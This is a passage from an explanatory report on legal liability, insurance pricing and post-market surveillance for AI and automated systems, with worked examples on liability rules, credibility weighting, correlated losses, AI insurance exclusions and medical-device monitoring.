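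The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But people who lose only money get nothing under it, including customers whose AI agent makes a bad payment (ActuIA 2026, *Agents IA*) and loan applicants whom a model wrongly turns down. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in some of these cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

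Many countries looked likely to miss the deadline. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. It expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn. According to Januschewsky, Austria's parliament still had no government bill to consider on 4 December.

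National versions of the Directive will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. It adds that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

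The United Kingdom may end up with two systems. Northern Ireland has to implement the Directive by the same date, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, while England, Wales and Scotland keep the law the courts applied in *Gee* and *Hastings*. A patient in Belfast with a faulty implant could then rely on presumptions that a patient in Glasgow with the same implant and injury could not.

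## Insurance and liability for expected harm

Negligence and product liability both require a court to find something wrong with someone's conduct or with a product before an injured person receives money. An insurer can predict what injuries will cost without any such finding. If a company expects 200 injuries a year at $50,000 each, it can budget $10 million for them as it budgets for rent. More than a century ago, legislators used this idea to build a compensation system for people injured at work.

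### From blame to a cost of doing business

In nineteenth-century France, a worker who lost a hand in a machine generally had to prove that the employer was at fault. The philosopher François Ewald describes in *L'État providence* (1986) how statistics changed the way lawmakers saw such accidents. An industry had roughly the same number every year, whoever was working, even though each one looked like bad luck or carelessness. People began to speak of "professional risk", meaning that accidents were a regular consequence of running machines and that the employer should bear their cost along with the other costs of production.

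A French law of 9 April 1898 required employers in the industries it covered to pay for accidents at work regardless of fault. In exchange, workers gave up full damages. Someone left permanently unable to work, for example, received a pension of two-thirds of their former wages. A court could still raise the pension if the employer had behaved inexcusably, or lower it if the worker had.

Before compensation laws, an employer in the United States could defeat an injured worker's claim by showing that the worker had been careless, had accepted the danger by taking the job, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. The legal historian John Fabian Witt shows in *The Accidental Republic* (2004) that compulsory compensation was one of several responses to workplace injuries. Workers ran their own insurance societies, and some large employers set up relief funds. New York passed a compensation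 law in 1910, but its highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, holding that the state could not take money from an employer who was not at fault. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 workers. New York then amended its constitution to allow compulsory compensation, and by 1920 most states had compensation laws.

These laws gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but the effect depended on the industry. Economists who studied the early laws found that deaths from machinery fell in manufacturing, while Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Factory owners could fit guards to their machines, but mine owners could not easily supervise men working alone underground and may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them. Charging a company for harm reduces the harm only if the company can prevent it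 for less than it would pay.

### Three rules for the same harm

A legislator could charge for automated decisions in a similar way. Let N be the number of decisions, p the share of them that harm someone, and L the average loss. Let p* be a harm rate that the legislator regards as acceptable, such as the rate among people doing the same job. The developer could then pay under any of three rules:

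- **Strict liability:** N × p × L, whatever the value of p.
- **A threshold rule:** nothing while p is at or below p*, and N × p × L above it.
- **An excess rule:** nothing while p is at or below p*, and N × (p − p*) × L above it.

The system-wide defect test is a threshold rule. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, each harmful one costs its victim $50,000, and p* is 0.0003.

| Rule | Developer pays at p = 0.0002 | Victims bear | Developer pays at p = 0.0004 | Victims bear |
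|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $0 | $20 million | $0 |
| Threshold rule | $0 | $10 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Excess rule | $0 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |

At the lower rate, 200 people are harmed, and they are compensated only under strict liability. At the higher rate, 400 people are harmed, and each receives $12,500 under the excess rule, a quarter of their loss.

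The rules also give developers different incentives to improve. Cutting p by 0.0001 prevents 100 injuries, or $5 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer saves that $5 million, so it makes every improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under the threshold rule, going from 0.0004 to 0.0003 saves the developer $20 million, so it might spend $12 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Going from 0.0003 to 0.0002 saves it nothing, so it would turn down an improvement costing $1 million. The excess rule gives the developer the same incentive as strict liability when p is above p*, but no incentive to reduce p below p*.

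Strict liability also affects how much people use the system. At p = 0.0002, the average decision causes $10 of harm. A developer that pays for this harm has to add $10 to its price, and a customer who gains only $4 from a decision won't buy it. If the victims bear the harm instead, the customer buys the decision anyway, and the customer and victims have a combined net loss of $6.

A court applying strict liability needs to know only who was harmed and how much they lost. The other two rules also require it to choose p* and measure p, which involves all the difficulties of measuring a record. If a system's true injury rate is 0.00028, a million decisions will still produce more than 300 injuries about 11% of the time, and under a threshold rule the developer would owe over $15 million through bad luck.

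However, strict liability can discourage a company from adopting a safer system if the workers it replaces create liability only when they are negligent. Suppose workers injure 300 of every million customers, 60 of them through carelessness, and each injury is valued at $50,000. Their employer pays $3 million for the 60 careless injuries. A system that injures 200 of every million customers costs its developer $10 million under strict liability. Replacing the workers therefore reduces total harm by $5 million but raises the liability bill by $7 million.

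In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), law professor Bryant Walker Smith expects manufacturers to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, because there will be fewer crashes but a larger share of them will lead to product liability claims. Buyers may notice the higher price of an automated car and overlook the savings on insurance. Smith suggests that selling rides instead of cars would help, since the company could spread its liability costs over many fares. Smith's rough estimates suggest that the costs would be large but not extraordinary, and that existing product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving.

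Smith distinguishes how large a company's liability is from how uncertain it is. A manufacturer can include predictable costs in its price, but if it can't predict them, it may delay a useful product or charge far too much for it, and its insurer may refuse coverage. Strict liability has the further advantage of making costs easier to predict, since the developer only has to forecast injuries and losses, not what a court will think of its design.

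### When nobody was careless

*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) focuses on accidents caused by situations that a machine's designers did not foresee. It calls these "design limitations" and distinguishes them from malfunctions such as software bugs. For example, a self-driving car may lack the information that teenagers race on a certain street at weekends. The paper argues that ordinary product liability wouldn't treat this lack of information as a defect, even though more research, or sharing data between cars, might have prevented the accident.

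*Liability for Robots* (2021), a draft of the proposal, sets out a rule of "manufacturer residual liability". If the operator or the victim was negligent, the negligent person bears the cost. Otherwise the manufacturer pays, whether or not its design was defective. According to the draft, operators and victims then still have a reason to take care, and the manufacturer has a reason to invest in safety. The manufacturer includes its expected payments in the price, which makes safer robots cheaper than dangerous ones and discourages people from using robots where the benefit is small.

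Suppose a system harms 400 people. The operator was careless in 80 cases, the victim was careless in 20, and nobody was careless in the other 300. If each person's losses are $50,000, operators pay $4 million, the careless victims bear $1 million and the manufacturer pays $15 million. The court has to judge single acts by people, but not the machine's decision or its error rate.

This would help many of the patients whom negligence law fails when their doctor relies on a tool the doctor can't check. By contrast, Guerra and colleagues report that US courts have generally held airlines liable for accidents involving autopilots, while manufacturers have mostly avoided liability. One reason is that pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it if necessary.

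The proposal is weak where bad design causes human carelessness. If a screen shows so many false alarms that nurses stop reading them, a nurse who misses a real one may be negligent, and her hospital would pay. The manufacturer would have little reason under this rule to fix the screen. Claimants would still need ordinary product liability for such cases.

It can also be unclear what counts as harm by the machine. A car that hits a pedestrian has clearly injured someone, but a patient whose cancer a model missed was already ill, and perhaps no doctor would have found the cancer either. Even when liability doesn't depend on fault, a court must decide what would have happened if the machine had acted differently.

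### Paying a share when the cause is uncertain

Courts have sometimes let a claimant recover damages without proving who caused the injury. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later Sindell couldn't show whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that her mother hadn't taken its pills.

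A company with 20% of the market would pay about 20% of every such claim. Over many claims, its payments would roughly match the harm its own pills did. This avoids the incentive problem in the blue-bus puzzle, where the largest company would pay for every accident. The method works best when the products are nearly identical. DES makers used a common formula, but two AI models for the same task can have very different error rates, so market share would be a poor measure of the harm each caused.

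The law professor David Rosenberg made a more general proposal in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). Group statistics may show that a chemical caused many cancers without showing which ones. If courts ask whether the chemical doubled the risk, either every victim wins or none does. Rosenberg proposed that a company pay each victim in proportion to the probability that its chemical caused the illness. He wanted courts to decide these cases collectively, using standard schedules of damages and funds that work much like insurance.

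The hospital in the earlier example used a model with an error rate of 0.19% when it could have had one with 0.1%, so none of its 1,900 victims passes the doubling test. Under proportional liability, each victim would recover 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of their loss. The hospital would pay the equivalent of 900 full losses, which equals the extra harm. This is the excess rule with p* set to the careful alternative's error rate.

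The hospital therefore has the right incentive, but nobody receives full compensation. Some people receive money even though the better model would have harmed them too, and others receive only 47% of their damages for an injury it would have prevented. When courts can rerun each case through the better model, they should do so instead of awarding everyone a fraction.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that an employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only for its share of the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Many workers had several employers, some of which no longer existed, so their families would have received only part of the compensation. Within months, Parliament rejected proportional payment for mesothelioma and restored full liability.

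### Turning a record into a premium

If a company insures itself against paying for harm, it may seem to lose its reason to prevent it. Insurers try to keep that reason alive through experience rating, which raises or lowers a customer's premium according to its past claims. They have to avoid reacting too strongly to luck, so they combine the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

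estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Z is the "credibility" of the customer's record and n is its exposure. The constant k is the amount of exposure at which both rates count equally. Actuaries calculate k by dividing the typical variation within one customer's results by the variation between customers' true rates. If true rates differ a lot between customers, k is small and even a short record gets a lot of weight.

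Suppose a clinic's model has made 200,000 decisions and harmed 60 people, a rate of 0.03%, while similar clinics average 0.02%. If k is 300,000, the clinic's own record gets a weight Z of 0.4, and the estimated rate is 0.024%. With a loss of $50,000 per person harmed, the insurer would charge the clinic $12 per decision before expenses, instead of the $10 that the average clinic pays or the $15 it would pay based on its own record alone.

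*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles. The overall rate, including minor crashes, was 5.59 per million miles.

| City | Crashes per million miles | Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
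| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that k is about 56 million miles, which is surprisingly high given that San Francisco alone had 254 crashes. If chance were the only source of variation within a city, the same formula would give every city a weight of at least 0.9. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between software versions and three-month periods, and found that the rates varied far more than chance would explain.

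Part of that variation may come from the mileage estimates. Waymo publishes total miles, and Jang divided the recent miles among the cities by each city's share of all Waymo's miles through 2025. This method would assign too few miles to a city where the fleet had grown quickly and make it look more dangerous than it is, which could explain some of Austin's high rate. But Jang is right that new software makes old claims and old mileage weaker guides to a fleet's risk.

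Jang also predicts crash rates for cities where an insurer has no data, using data from cities with similar roads and traffic. The median prediction for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. San Francisco, the most similar city in the data, had 6.98. The prediction is probably low because the model attributes most of the crashes to the software version that dominates the data, and the forecast doesn't appear to assume that Boston's cars would run it. An insurer that set its price by the median could charge a fraction of its costs.

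Insurers also need data on claims, because many crashes never lead to one. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. Swiss Re's benchmark implied about 26 injury claims over that distance, so even with only two, an exact interval puts the reduction between 72% and 99%. Compared with drivers of recent car models, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

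A claims record is useful to an insurer because it counts the claims the insurer may have to pay, but it measures safety less directly. People may be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, and a cyclist who cannot show who was at fault may not claim at all. The number of claims also doesn't measure their cost. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have 10 claims at $20,000 each and an automated fleet has 2 at $100,000 each. The fleet has 80% fewer claims, but its premium should be the same because both sets of claims total $200,000.

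After the IIHS published its Waymo study, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a US trade group, said that insurers still needed credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC did not think insurers could price automated miles differently from human ones without these data. The request is reasonable, since even a minor crash may damage expensive sensors in the bumper.

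### Insurance on a model's accuracy

Some insurers now cover a model's mistakes directly. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it issued its first such policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model. Before selling a policy, the company looks at how the developer built the model, whether the training data represent the cases the model will handle, and how the developer monitors and updates it. The company then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

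A Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) presentation treats an insured model as a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate, which can change in two ways after training. The inputs may change, as when a clinic starts seeing older patients, or the relationship between input and answer may change, as when criminals invent a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary spending. In both cases, a good test result from last year is weak evidence of the model's current error rate.

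The policies differ in when they pay. In one of Munich Re's examples, a developer guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the insurer covers the loss from each one it misses. This resembles strict liability. Another policy pays a car manufacturer if the error rate of its quality-control model rises above an agreed threshold. In a third example, on Munich Re's website, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This is close to the reasonable-driver test.

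In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic, with Munich Re, began selling AI developers insurance for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that the companies settle claims from measured performance data, without a long investigation.

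Suppose an insurance contract sets a target of 98% accuracy and the model gets 2,500 of 100,000 decisions wrong. That is 500 more errors than the target allows, far too many to attribute to chance. With 25 errors in 1,000 decisions, the error rate would be the same, but a model that meets the target would do at least that badly about one time in six. The contract therefore has to specify how many decisions the parties will check, who checks them and what counts as an error, or the insurer will often pay for errors that are due to chance.

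Munich Re considers this insurance suitable for frequent small errors that add up to a large loss. Such errors rarely lead to lawsuits, because each victim has too little at stake. Most of its policies pay out even if no one is legally liable, but the person harmed doesn't necessarily get paid. If a bank's model wrongly rejects 500 good borrowers, the bank can insure the profit it lost on them. The borrowers receive nothing unless the bank owes them damages. Munich Re also sells a policy for that situation, which covers lawsuits over discrimination and other liabilities.

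Mosaic's and Munich Re's descriptions of these products are sales material, and neither company publishes how often the policies pay out. The insurance could still improve accountability, because an insurer with its own money at risk has a strong reason to check a developer's error rate. A regulator could learn a good deal from the prices if insurers had to disclose them.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

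Insurance works because the total number of many separate misfortunes tends to be predictable. If 10,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of a crash this year, the insurer expects 100 crashes. If the crashes are independent, the variance of that number is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, and the standard deviation is about 10. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident of receiving between 80 and 120 claims.

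This changes when 10,000 customers use the same model. Let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' losses. The variance of the total is the sum of each customer's variance and the covariance of every pair, and there are so many pairs that even a small correlation matters:

variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 101, and the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 100. The insurer still expects 100 losses but can no longer be confident of having fewer than 200.

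Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem of correlated losses. With 1,000,000 customers, the standard deviation of total losses would be about 1% of the expected total if losses were independent. With a correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses, it would be about 99%, almost the same as with 10,000 customers.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses can allow a disastrous year. Suppose the model harms 0.9% of customers in 99 years out of 100, and a bad update raises the figure to 10.9% in the other year. The average is then 1% and the correlation is exactly 0.01. With 10,000 customers and a loss of $50,000 for each one harmed, an ordinary year costs the insurer about $4.5 million and the bad year costs $54.5 million. If the insurer charges $5 million a year in total, it makes $500,000 in each ordinary year and loses $49.5 million in the bad one, equal to the total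 profit from the other 99.

Experience rating gives little protection here. An insurer that has seen only ordinary years may think its premium is too high and lower it. There is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without a bad year, and no model has been on sale for 30 years.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how a badly calibrated vision system in a factory could approve an entire run of defective products before anyone noticed. This could produce thousands of identical claims, whereas a human inspector might have let one bad item through.

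Lawyers may argue over whether an insurer should treat the injuries from one flaw as a single event or as many. Suppose a flaw costs 1,000 injured people $50,000 each, and the company's policy covers losses above $100,000 per event, up to $1 million. If the flaw counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million of the $50 million. If each injury is a separate event, every loss falls below $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing. With a smaller deductible, the company would usually prefer to count each injury separately. Many US courts count causes instead of injuries, but they disagree about how far back to trace a cause.

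An insurer can limit its losses by capping each policy, buying reinsurance and covering customers who use different models. But different models may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An insurer that covers ten developers may therefore be much less diversified than it thinks, especially if several of them built their products on the same underlying model.

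### Cover and exclusions in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI. An ordinary liability policy might therefore cover an AI-related injury because it didn't exclude it, which insurers call "silent AI". Lyons compares this to the "silent" cover for hacking that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago. They responded by excluding hacking losses and selling separate cyber policies.

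In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The insurer Berkley had already introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors and professionals, among others. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

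The wording of AI exclusions will probably lead to disputes. As Lyons explains, ISO's broadest form excludes harm "arising out of" a system that learned from data and can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but a model that scores a photograph of a mole from 0 to 1 may not, depending on whether a score counts as a "response". US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might also refuse to cover injuries from a collapsed ladder because an engineer had used a chatbot while designing it.

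By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's forms. An executive at ISO's parent company, Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expected some form of AI exclusion to spread quickly to most kinds of policy, but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead. She noted that no leading case had yet tested the new wording.

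In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by finding cover for clients, so the warning is unsurprising, but the ladder example suggests it is right. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, while US insurers still focus on exclusions.

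Some US insurers have nevertheless chosen to cover AI. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions on 2 December 2026 that explicitly cover errors in AI output. They would cover a technology company, for example, if a customer sued it for negligence because its AI product's performance had deteriorated over time. Unlike Munich Re's performance policies, this cover applies only when somebody brings a legal claim accusing the company of doing something wrong.

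Insurers may already be paying for more AI losses than they realise. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because many losses appear as ordinary cyber or liability claims. Future losses are also harder to price, because an insurer that doesn't record whether a model was involved can't calculate how often models cause claims or how strongly those claims are correlated.

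Exclusions matter to injured people as well as to companies. Workers' compensation laws generally required employers to buy insurance or prove that they could pay without it. Outside a few fields such as driving, companies that use AI have no comparable duty. A patient could therefore win a $500,000 judgment against a small clinic whose policy excludes AI and find that the clinic can pay only a fraction of that.

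## Medical devices: watching a product after it is sold

Insurers struggle to price AI partly because few people have counted how often models cause harm. Regulators of medical devices have collected records of harm for decades. They let many products onto the market after a small trial, or because a product closely resembles an older one. They then rely on post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing data on how a product performs once it is on sale. They look for a signal, a pattern strong enough to call for an investigation.

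### From an incident to a recall

Suppose an infusion pump in an American hospital gives a patient too much of a drug and the patient dies. The hospital has 10 working days to tell the manufacturer and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report either event to the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone next time. Hospitals don't have to report such malfunctions, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The rules for hospitals don't cover physicians' offices.

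The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. A company can file a report without admitting that its device caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report. If a company fails to file, US law treats the device as misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or take the company to court.

A cluster of reports may lead the FDA to order a study under Section 522 of the federal food and drug law, a power that covers certain medium- and high-risk devices. JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages* lists recalls and published research among the other things that can prompt an order. The manufacturer must start the study within 15 months, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA '522' Guidance*. Under the regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 21*, a manufacturer that doesn't carry out the study faces seizure of its devices, an injunction, civil penalties or prosecution.

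Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* notes that the agency orders one only in rare cases, when a company won't act on a risk to health. A recalled device doesn't always go back to the factory. For software, a recall is often an update or a new warning.

The European Union's system has similar steps, but the manufacturer reports to a national authority:

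| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Manufacturer reports within 30 days | Manufacturer reports within 10 days |
| Serious injury | Manufacturer reports within 30 days | Manufacturer reports within 15 days |
| Urgent threat to public health | Manufacturer reports within 5 working days | Manufacturer reports within 2 days |
| Rise in less serious incidents | No separate report | Manufacturer files a trend report |
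| Manufacturer won't act | FDA can order a recall | National authority can restrict or withdraw the device |

### Europe's duty to report a trend

European manufacturers must also look for problems that no single incident would reveal. They must write a surveillance plan before selling a device and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, periodic safety reports afterwards. A notified body (an organisation that certifies products) reviews the reports for implants and other high-risk devices. Member states set the penalties for breaking the rules.

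Article 88 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose the maker of a heart monitor expects its electrodes to give 2% of patients a rash. One rash needs no report. But if 300 of 10,000 patients get a rash, instead of the expected 200, the increase is about seven standard deviations and the maker must report it.

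The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* notes that a sister regulation for laboratory tests applies the same duty to "expected erroneous results". European law therefore already accepts that a diagnostic product will give some wrong answers, and has a procedure for when they become more common.

The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the expected rate, the statistical method and the period over which it counts cases. If the maker of the heart monitor had predicted rashes in 4% of patients, it would not have had to report a rate of 3%. Authorities can make their own assessment, but they need data to do so.

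### Reports without a denominator

Like an injured person's claim, an incident report leaves out all the times the device worked. Suppose device A has 50 reports from a million uses, and device B has 10 reports from 10,000 uses. B has fewer reports, but its reported failure rate is 20 times as high. MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, has no record of how often anyone uses a device, so the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare devices or judge whether a problem is growing. It adds that many events go unreported and that a report may be in the database without anyone having checked whether the device was the cause.

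A registry solves the denominator problem by recording every patient who receives a device. Joint registries log each hip or knee operation with the exact implant used. If a surgeon later replaces the implant, the registry links the second operation to the first. These records therefore show how many implants are in use and how long each has lasted.

The length of time matters because many implants are too new to have failed. Suppose surgeons have put in 1,000 hips and replaced 10 in the first year. Only 600 of the hips have been in place long enough to enter a second year, and surgeons replace 12 of those during it. Dividing 22 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 2.2%, which is too low because 400 hips never faced the second year. The registry instead multiplies the chances of surviving each year:

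0.990 × 0.980 = 0.970

The two-year failure rate is therefore about 3%.

### Funnel plots and cumulative sums

Once a registry has a rate for each hospital or product, it has to separate bad performance from bad luck. A funnel plot shows each hospital as a point, with its number of operations along the bottom and its failure rate up the side. If the expected rate is *p* and the hospital has done *n* operations, the plot's outer limits are roughly

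p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The limits form a funnel because they get closer together as *n* grows. With an expected rate of 1%, the upper limit is about 1.9% for 1,000 operations and 1.3% for 10,000. A hospital with 16 failures in 1,000 is inside the funnel, while one with 160 in 10,000 is well outside it, although both have a rate of 1.6%.

A funnel plot works well for comparing hospitals at one moment but is slow to show that something has changed, because years of good results dilute a few bad months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, shows a change sooner. Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients a month with a device that should fail in 1% of them, and wants to know soon if the rate has doubled. Each month it adds the number of failures to a running score and subtracts 1.5, which is halfway between the 1 failure it expects and the 2 it would expect if the rate had doubled. The clinic resets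 any negative score to zero, so a long run of good months can't offset later failures. It investigates when the score reaches 5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

No single month in this example is alarming, since even at a steady 1% failure rate, about one month in 50 has four or more failures. But the last six months had a total of 14 failures when the clinic expected 6, and the chart signals an alarm in month 10.

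With these settings, a device with a true failure rate of 1% sets off a false alarm about once every 23 years. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about nine months on average, and by then roughly nine extra patients have had a failure. The clinic could lower the alarm level to catch the change sooner, but it would get more false alarms. False alarms also add up across products. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). If each treated 100 patients a month and the FDA ran this chart on all of them, it would get about 70 false alarms a year.

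### A hip that failed its benchmark

Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known example of a device judged a failure by its results across many patients. Surgeons and regulators assess a hip implant by its revision rate, the share of implants that surgeons have to replace. In 2000 NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, set a benchmark that no more than 10% of implants of a given type should need revision within ten years.

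DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling a metal-on-metal hip implant called the ASR in 2003. Australia's joint registry flagged one version in 2007 for a higher revision rate than comparable hips. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in late 2009. It recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that surgeons had revised about 12% of one version and 13% of another within five years, already more than the ten-year limit. By the time of the recall, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASRs.

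The registry flagged the ASR three years before the worldwide recall, but a registry can't stop a company from selling a product. Someone with that power has to act on the signal, and the manufacturer has an obvious reason to blame surgeons for choosing the wrong patients or positioning the implant badly. The United States had no national joint registry when DePuy sold the ASR there. In 2011 the FDA used Section 522 to order 21 manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study their implants, but the ASR was already off the market.

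Registry data can also show which patients a device puts at risk. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Alison Smith and colleagues, 2012) covers about 400,000 operations in England and Wales. Among younger women, it reports a five-year revision rate of 6.1% for one common size of metal-on-metal hip and 1.6% for a standard metal-on-plastic one.

In 2014 NICE tightened its benchmark to 5% at ten years because most hip implants in use were already doing better than the old one. A public benchmark like this can become stricter as the technology improves, whereas Article 88 leaves the standard to the company. No regulator has yet set a comparable figure for the real-world error rate of AI devices as a group, and doing so would be hard because their tasks differ so much. A benchmark for one task, such as reading mammograms, seems more practical.

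### When a model gets worse without breaking

A model can get worse while its software runs perfectly, because of the same changes in the world around it that worry insurers. Engineers call this drift, and it can go unnoticed, whereas a worn hip implant eventually causes pain and an empty pacemaker battery sets off a warning.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, argue that incident reports are the wrong tool for finding such problems. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. That alone doesn't show a malfunction, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. A correct device would have about 80 ill patients, with a standard deviation of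 4, so the result is more than 12 standard deviations off. Checking the 100 patients together reveals the fault, while any incident reports would each describe an ordinary wrong prediction.

A developer can correct drift by retraining the model, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In this "predetermined change control plan", the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The developer of a skin-cancer model might promise to release a retrained version under the plan only if it catches at least 94% of melanomas in a fixed test and does no worse than the old version on any skin tone. This helps with judging new software by an old record, because the regulator knows what each release may change. But the test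 takes place before release, so it can't show how the new version performs in hospitals.

Such changes are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices, and two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The researchers caution against treating these two as the worst devices, since their makers may be the most diligent about reporting.

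The reports contained little that an investigator could use. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether a health professional had reported it. Manufacturers classed 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths, but both deaths appear to have been unrelated to the device. In another case, a HeartFlow heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company attributed the error to an analyst, not to its software.

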